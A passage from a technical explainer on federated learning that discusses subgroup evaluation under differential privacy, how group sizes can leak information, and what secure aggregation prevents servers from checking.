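Developers can also test the finished model on the reference group. Testing only on volunteers is misleading because the test data is missing the same people as the training data. Breaking the results down by subgroup helps if every subgroup has some contributors, but it can't show how the model performs for a subgroup that has none.

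Subgroup tests are also least precise for groups with few contributors, which is where they matter most. Suppose each user's device reports what share of its own test cases the model got right, and a trusted server adds noise at ε = 0.5 to each group's total. The measured accuracy would typically be off by 0.5 percentage points for the 540 contributors without the illness and by 9 points for the 30 with it. If each user belongs to only one group, testing several groups causes no more privacy loss per user than testing one. If the server tests by age, then by region and then by illness, each user is in several groups and the privacy losses add up.

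The size of a group can itself reveal information. Chaudhuri and Courtade explain that definitions of differential privacy that compare data sets with and without a person protect the number of contributors, but definitions that compare data sets in which one person's data is replaced with another's do not. A server that provides the stronger kind must also add noise to its counts of contributors.

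### What secure aggregation hides from the checks

With secure aggregation, the server can typically still identify which devices took part, so it can compare turnout by region or phone model with its list of users. But it can recover only the sum of their updates, so it can't look for contributors with unusual data, check whether a group's updates pull the model in a different direction, or change one person's weight after the update arrives.

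The server could publish the weight for each group and let each device apply the one for its user, so that nobody has to reveal their group. The server would then have to trust the devices, since a user could claim the weight for people with a rare illness to gain more influence over the model.

For subgroup tests, each device could send a list with one entry per group, filled with zeros except for its own group. The server would receive a total for each group without learning who belongs to it, although a group with a single member would still need noise to hide that person's result. This requires little communication for a test score, but for an update with a million parameters and ten groups, every device would have to send ten million numbers.

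The server could also run secure aggregation separately for the reference sample and compare its average update with that of the volunteers. The noise added for differential privacy makes this comparison difficult. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, the noise in the average of 500 updates would have a length of about 2, at least twice the length of the average update. Noise distorts a single number, such as the model's accuracy on the reference group, much less.
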